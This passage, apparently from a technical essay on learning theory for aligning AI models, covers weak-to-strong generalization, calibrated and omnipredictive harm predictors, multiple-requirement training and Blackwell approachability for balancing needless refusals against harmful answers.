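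*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of the improvement. It analyzes a simplified setting in which the strong model has already learned useful features in earlier training, and the weak labels show which ones matter for the task. The strong model can then do better than its teacher without losing what it knows about other tasks, although its accuracy on the new task is limited.

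Researchers need the correct answers to see that a student has improved on its teacher. If the teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student on 80%, the student must disagree with the teacher on at least 10% of the questions. A developer with only the teacher's labels would count all of those disagreements as errors by the student.

The experiments therefore use tasks with known answers, such as recognizing digits or answering factual questions, and hide the answers from the judge or the student. This is a fair test when the target is underdetermined by what the judge knows, but not when the target itself is indeterminate. Suppose people's labels conflict on whether an assistant should write letters in a dead son's name, and a strong model trained on those labels gives a consistent answer to every such request. The model may have learned a principle that its teachers were applying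 carelessly, or it may be giving whatever answer its earlier training favored. If the question has no correct answer, an experiment of this kind can't show that the model outperformed its teachers.

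## Learning guarantees that do not need one fixed target

A mistake bound counts wrong answers, so it does not apply when a question has no correct answer. Some results in learning theory require less than a rule that gives the correct response to every request. A developer can predict the consequences of an answer and let each company that uses the assistant decide when it should decline. The developer can also write many separate requirements instead of one objective, or keep the average of each of several kinds of error within a set limit.

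### Predicting outcomes instead of choosing responses

Suppose two companies with similar users build products on the same assistant. The cautious company considers a harmful answer four times as bad as a needless refusal, and the permissive company considers them equally bad. If answering a request leads to harm with probability p, the cautious company's expected loss is 4p from answering and 1 − p from declining, so the assistant should decline when p is above 20%. For the permissive company, it should decline when p is above 50%.

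A predictor can give each request a probability of harm. If a request gets 30%, a cautious company can decline it and a permissive one can answer it, without retraining the predictor.

| 1,000 requests with a 30% risk of harm | Cost of answering | Cost of declining |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious company | 300 × 4 = 1,200 | 700 |
| Permissive company | 300 | 700 |

An assistant trained only on the cautious company's loss function would decline both requests with a 30% risk and requests with a 90% risk. The permissive company couldn't tell from those refusals which requests had the lower risk.

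The predictions have to be calibrated, which means that harm follows in 30% of the cases where the prediction is 30%, and likewise for every other value. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that people who act on calibrated predictions will have the average loss they calculated from them, and that no other way of turning the predictions into responses would have a lower average loss.

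This guarantee is weak because it compares only responses based on the predictions. Suppose half of all requests name a weapon, and answering leads to harm in 50% of those cases and 10% of the others, or 30% overall. A predictor that predicts 30% for every request is calibrated, but the cautious company using it would decline everything, for a loss of 700 per 1,000 requests. Declining only the requests that name a weapon would give a loss of 250 for needless refusals and 4 × 50 = 200 for harmful answers, or 450 in total.

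### Omniprediction and multicalibration

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, define a predictor that does well by this stricter comparison. Let C be a class of rules, such as the 1,024 warning-sign rules, and let L be a family of loss functions. A predictor f is an omnipredictor for L and C, with error δ, if for every loss in L there is a function k such that

expected loss of k(f(x)) ≤ expected loss of the best rule in C for that loss + δ.

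The best rule can be different for every company, but all the companies use the same f. Each company needs only its own k, which it can calculate from its costs without any data. Using its k, the cautious company declines above 20%.

Their method is to make f multicalibrated. Among requests with the same prediction, the decisions of any rule in C should then be almost uncorrelated with whether harm follows. With y equal to 1 if answering leads to harm and 0 otherwise, and c(x) equal to 1 if the rule declines, the condition is that

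|E[c(x) · y] − E[c(x)] · E[y]| ≤ α

on average over the groups of requests that share a prediction. The predictor that always says 30% fails this for the rule "decline if the request names a weapon", because the difference is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.10. A predictor that says 50% for requests that name a weapon and 10% for the rest passes, and it leads the cautious company to the cheaper policy.

The main theorem covers convex losses, for which the loss of a compromise between two responses is never more than the average of their losses. If the loss changes by at most B when the probability of declining goes from 0 to 1, a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor with error 2αB, plus a small term that applies only to some losses and isn't needed here. For the cautious company, B = 4, so α must be at most 0.00125 to guarantee an excess loss of at most 0.01 per request.

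To see why it works, we can compare the company's response with a rule in C on all the requests with a prediction of 30%. Because the loss is convex, replacing the rule's responses to the harmful requests with their average, and doing the same for the harmless ones, doesn't raise its loss. Multicalibration makes these two averages nearly equal, so the rule does hardly better than a single response to the whole group, and the company already chose the best single response for a 30% risk.

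In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail for nonconvex losses and for comparisons with rules that apply a cutoff to functions in C.

### A loop of corrections that ends without a target

A developer can build such predictors by correcting them repeatedly, and the corrections end even if identical requests have different outcomes. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual argument for a simpler condition, multiaccuracy, which requires the prediction errors y − p(x) to be nearly uncorrelated with every rule in C.

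Suppose some rule violates the condition, so that E[c(x)(y − p(x))] is above ε. The developer raises the prediction by ε on every request the rule declines. The new average squared error is

E[(y − p − εc)²] ≤ E[(y − p)²] − 2ε² + ε²,

so it falls by at least ε². (If the correlation is negative, she lowers the predictions instead.) If every prediction starts at 50%, the squared error starts at 1/4. It can't fall below zero, so she makes at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 2,500 for ε = 1%.

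Each correction requires someone to find a pattern across many requests, so a single complaint is not enough. The resulting predictor may also be useless. Suppose each of the ten warning signs appears in half of all requests, independently of the others, and harm follows exactly when the tenth sign is present. A predictor that assigns harm a 100% probability when the first sign is present and 0% otherwise is right only half the time. But if C contains only rules that count the signs, this predictor is perfectly multiaccurate, because swapping the first and tenth signs doesn't change the count.

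That predictor isn't calibrated, since harm follows in only half of the cases where it predicts a 100% chance of harm, so multicalibration would rule it out. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) explain in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* that a developer can reach multicalibration efficiently if she has a learner that finds the groups where predictions are too high or too low.

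### How much data omniprediction takes

Serving every company takes little more data than serving one. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) consider all companies that have bounded losses and act on the predictions as if they were the true probabilities. With n examples and a comparison class of VC dimension d, the best achievable excess loss is on the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is also the best rate for a single loss.

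Multicalibration needs more data because it adds an error of order n^(−2/5). Halving that error takes about 5.7 times as much data, while halving √(d/n) takes four times as much. Gibbs and Tibshirani give a method that avoids this added error.

Little data is enough only when the comparison is with a limited class. To match the best possible use of the requests, the developer would have to learn the true probabilities. If those probabilities can vary with ten numerical features in any reasonably smooth way, halving the average error can take 4,096 times as much data.

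*Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023) considers a setting where an opponent chooses the requests and outcomes. For a finite class of yes-or-no rules, a single stream of predictions can keep average regret after T rounds on the order of 1/√T for a broad family of losses at once, but the algorithm is slow for large classes. The paper's efficient algorithm for linear rules guarantees only average regret on the order of T^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, that is 10% after 100 million rounds, compared with 0.01% for the first algorithm.

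### What counts as harm

Omniprediction still requires people to agree on which answers are harmful, though not on how bad a harmful answer is. The training data has to contain a 0 or a 1 for each outcome. When a parent asks for a science curriculum without evolution, some people would say that writing it harms the child and others would disagree. "Harm" may be as contested as "intended behavior", in which case the predictor has no fixed outcome to predict.

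The developer could choose a more concrete outcome to predict, such as whether a poisoning is reported within 30 days, but this leaves out most kinds of harm. Or she could predict the share of a fixed panel that would call an answer harmful. A company with a 20% threshold would then let a fifth of the panel block an answer. This policy is definite, but the company needs a reason to accept it, as it would for any of the fair processes discussed earlier.

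Another difficulty is that when the assistant declines a request, nobody finds out whether answering would have led to harm. To keep the predictions calibrated on risky requests, the developer must either let the assistant answer some of them or rely on experts' estimates.

### Many requirements instead of one objective

The companies above still have a single loss each. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, doubt that anyone can write one loss that captures what people want from a complex system, and replace it with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement, which they call a proxy, consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations and a threshold τ. A model h meets the requirement if its average loss on D is at most τ. If 𝒯 is the distribution from which the requirements come, the aim is to minimize

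Pr[average loss of h on D > τ], with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from 𝒯.

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. With some invented numbers, the problem looks like this.

| | Loss on ordinary roads | Loss in hazards | Average, with one hazard per 10,000 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.1000 |
| Model B | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.1050 |
| Threshold | 0.110 | 0.020 | – |

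Model A has the lower average, although it is far more dangerous. With separate requirements, B meets both and A fails one. Imitating people even better on ordinary roads would not offset A's failure, because reducing a loss that is already under its threshold doesn't count. The rarity of hazards no longer matters either, since the developer decides how much weight the hazard requirement gets. For an assistant, one requirement could limit how often it refuses nurses' questions about doses, and another could limit how often it reveals a home address.

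Many different models may meet all the requirements, so the developer doesn't need to identify one correct response to each request.

### From tested requirements to untested ones

A model that meets the requirements used in training may not meet others of the same kind, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose testing the finished model on requirements not used in training. The developer draws n new requirements from 𝒯, takes k fresh examples of each, and accepts the model only if its average loss on each requirement's examples is within the threshold.

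Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and she wants to rule out models that exceed the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of requirements. The theorem requires k = 35 examples for each of n = 600 requirements, or 21,000 examples in total. If a model violates a requirement by that much, it fails the 35-example test at least half the time. Each new requirement therefore has at least a 0.5% chance of exposing a bad model, so the probability that a bad model passes all 600 is at most 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%.

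But good models would also fail with these numbers. If every threshold is a 5% failure rate and a model's true rate is 1%, the model still has about a 5% chance of failing at least two of a requirement's 35 examples, which puts it over the threshold. It would almost never pass all 600 requirements. With 500 examples per requirement, or 300,000 in total, it would almost always pass them all.

The guarantee holds for any model, however large, because the model is fixed before the test. If the developer changes the model in response to the results, she needs new requirements to test it again.

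Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training loop called proxy-boosting. Each round gives more weight to the requirements that recent models violated and trains a model on the weighted average of the losses. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it is used. The method assumes that some model in the class meets almost every requirement by a margin γ, and that training finds a model within ξ of the best weighted average in every round, with ξ below γ.

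If γ − ξ is 0.1 and there are 600 training requirements, the theorem requires about 30,000 rounds to meet all of them with 95% confidence. Each round trains a model, so running the loop in this form would be impractical for a large model. The guarantee covers only the requirements used in training, and it is an open question in general how many of these a learner needs before it does well on new ones.

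This question is easy to answer for small classes. If the developer knows every average loss exactly and one of the 1,024 warning-sign rules meets 993 randomly drawn requirements, she can be 95% confident that it violates at most 1% of the requirements in 𝒯. The number of requirements she must draw grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, so this argument gives no useful guarantee for a large neural network.

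The margin assumption is a form of realizability that applies to requirements instead of labels. It fails if the requirements conflict. For example, no model can answer 90% of requests for a home address, as the people asking want, and also decline 90% of them, as their neighbors want.

The developer also has to choose 𝒯, and every guarantee is relative to that choice. If nobody thinks of a kind of request, 𝒯 gives it no weight, and passing the test gives no evidence about how the model handles it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write requirements, but point out that this system may have the same blind spots as the model under test. I think the dependence on 𝒯 is the weakest part of the proposal, because the cases that matter most for safety are often ones nobody listed.

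### Keeping average losses within limits

Requirements that conflict on a single request may still be compatible on average. In 1956, the mathematician David Blackwell studied games in which each round produces several losses at once. For an AI model, one loss could measure needless refusals and another harmful answers. The learner tries to bring these losses, each averaged over time, into an acceptable region S, rather than minimize a single total.

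Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give the definition and the condition for success. S is approachable if some learner can make the distance between its average losses and S shrink to zero, whatever the opponent does. If S is closed and convex, which holds when it consists of upper limits on each loss, then

S is approachable exactly when, for every strategy y of the opponent, the learner has a response x whose expected losses lie in S.

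The condition lets the learner see y before it responds. In the actual game the learner responds without seeing y, so it usually can't get into S in a single round, but the theorem shows that it can get there on average.

Suppose an assistant can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the opponent makes a share q of them harmful. If the assistant declines with probability p, then a share p(1 − q) of all requests are needless refusals and a share (1 − p)q are harmful answers. The developer wants at most a share a of needless refusals and at most a share b of harmful answers. For every q there is a p that meets both limits exactly when

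√a + √b ≥ 1.

Limits of 25% each just satisfy this condition, but limits of 20% each don't. If a random half of the requests are harmful, the two kinds of error add up to 50% whatever the assistant does, and the 20% limits allow a total of only 40%. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) states the general result that if a learner can't approach a convex set, the opponent can keep the average away from it.

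An assistant that recognizes most requests can do much better. If at most 10% of requests are ambiguous to it, the condition becomes √a + √b ≥ √0.1 ≈ 0.316.

| Limit on harmful answers | Lowest possible limit on needless refusals, all requests ambiguous | Lowest possible limit on needless refusals, 10% ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 4.7% |
| 4% | 64% | 1.4% |
| 9% | 49% | 0.03% |

Blackwell's strategy corrects whichever averages are too high, in proportion to the excess. Suppose all requests are ambiguous and both limits are 25%. After 100 rounds, 31% of requests have led to needless refusals and 29% to harmful answers, so the excesses are 6 and 4 percentage points. The assistant should now decline with probability 4/(6 + 4) = 40%. The expected loss, weighted by the excesses, is then 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.024 if the next request is harmless and 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 if it is harmful. Both are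 below the weighted sum at the limits, 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, so on average the next round pulls the averages back toward the region where both limits are met.

In this example, the distance to the region after T rounds is typically at most about 1.03/√T, or about one percentage point after 10,000 rounds. Abernethy and colleagues proved that anyone can convert an algorithm that achieves low regret with linear losses into one that achieves approachability, and the reverse.

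### What limits on averages can't do

Approachability can be used even if there is no fact about which of two judges is right. In an earlier example, two judges disagreed on 20% of prompts. The developer can treat the assistant's error rate under each judge's labels as a separate loss and limit both to 10%. The assistant meets the limits by siding with each judge on half of the disputed prompts, and both judges' labels stay in the data. Limits of 5% each would be impossible, because the two error rates add up to at least 20%.

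Whether this is acceptable depends on what the errors are. If the assistant gives out home addresses in half of the disputed cases, the average may be within the limit, but protecting some people's addresses does not help the people whose addresses it gave out.

Averages over time also permit bursts of bad behavior. An assistant that gave no harmful answers in 10,000 rounds could then give 416 in a row and stay below a limit of 4%. This makes approachability a poor safeguard against rare disasters, which later good behavior cannot make up for.

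The developer also has to choose the limits and say which refusals are needless and which answers are harmful. Both labels have to arrive after each round, or at least often enough to estimate the averages.

Few developers seem to use the method. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes research that treats people's preferences about safety, helpfulness and tone as separate losses. It adds that the convergence theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks and that widely deployed RLHF systems don't work this way. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a simpler version of the idea, in which the system tries to be helpful but its response has to reach a threshold for harmlessness.

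### What survives each failure

The assumption of a fixed target fails in several ways, and in each case a different object replaces the target function. In the table, H is the class of rules, R is a class of possible standards, and T is the number of rounds.

| Failure | What replaces the target function | Guarantee that survives | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer depends on unobserved context | A function of request and context, or the probability of each outcome if the context stays hidden | At most k · log₂\|H\| mistakes with k observed contexts; otherwise low regret or omniprediction | Contexts and class fixed in advance; a well-defined outcome |
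| Several answers are acceptable | A set-valued target | At most log₂\|R\| mistakes from correct demonstrations | The true standard is in a known finite class R |
| Some cases are undefined | A partial target | Low error on the defined requests if the VC dimension is finite | Only defined requests count |
| The standard drifts | A sequence of rules | Low dynamic regret; finitely many mistakes if the number of changes is capped | Few changes, or small ones |
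| The assistant influences people | A score for whole histories | Policy regret of order T^(2/3) | Somebody has chosen the score, and reactions fade |
| The standard is the end point of reflection | The limit of a sequence of verdicts | Error of at most d + e, where e is the disagreement with present verdicts and d is how much reflection would still change them | The limit exists, and d has a known bound |
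| The assistant or its judges lack an ability | A confidence threshold for answering, or the result of a debate | Abstaining is correct below the threshold; ideal debaters can recover the answers to a large class of problems | A known penalty for errors; debaters able to find flaws |

Omniprediction belongs mainly in the first row. Both requirements and limits on averages can help in any row where people can still say what counts as an error. Limits on averages also help when people's values conflict.

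### When a loop of corrections ends

Correcting bad responses one at a time is guaranteed to end if every correction is accurate and some rule in a finite class, chosen in advance, is acceptable on every request. The guarantee still holds if the rule uses observed context or the standard changes a limited number of times. With 1,024 warning-sign rules, there are at most ten mistakes for a single standard, 500 for 50 contexts, and 110 for one standard that changes ten times on known dates.

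The loop that builds a multiaccurate predictor ends without any such rule, but bad outcomes continue after it stops revising the predictions. The permissive company still answers requests with a 30% risk, and 300 of every 1,000 lead to harm.

In other cases, the developer can keep the error rate low but never finishes correcting errors. If the standard changes every 1,000 rounds forever, on known dates, a learner choosing among 1,024 rules makes at most ten mistakes per period. Its error rate is at most 1%, but its total number of mistakes can grow without limit. Low regret and approachability are guarantees of this kind. The error rate they allow depends on the best rule available or on the limits the developer chose, so it may not be low.

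Neither guarantee holds when the corrections carry too little information about the standard. This happens if the standard changes too often to follow, if reflection might still reverse any number of verdicts, or if nobody can check the answers. It also happens if the assistant's influence on people never fades, or if the developer sees only demonstrations and the class of possible standards is too large.

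Handling each failure separately also doesn't guarantee that the system can handle them together. Suppose an assistant serves 50 contexts, and the standard in each changes ten times on known dates. Over 10,000 requests, the bound would be tolerable for the contexts alone or for the changes alone. Together, the bound is 50 × 11 × 10 = 5,500 mistakes, more than the 5,000 that a coin flip would make on average.
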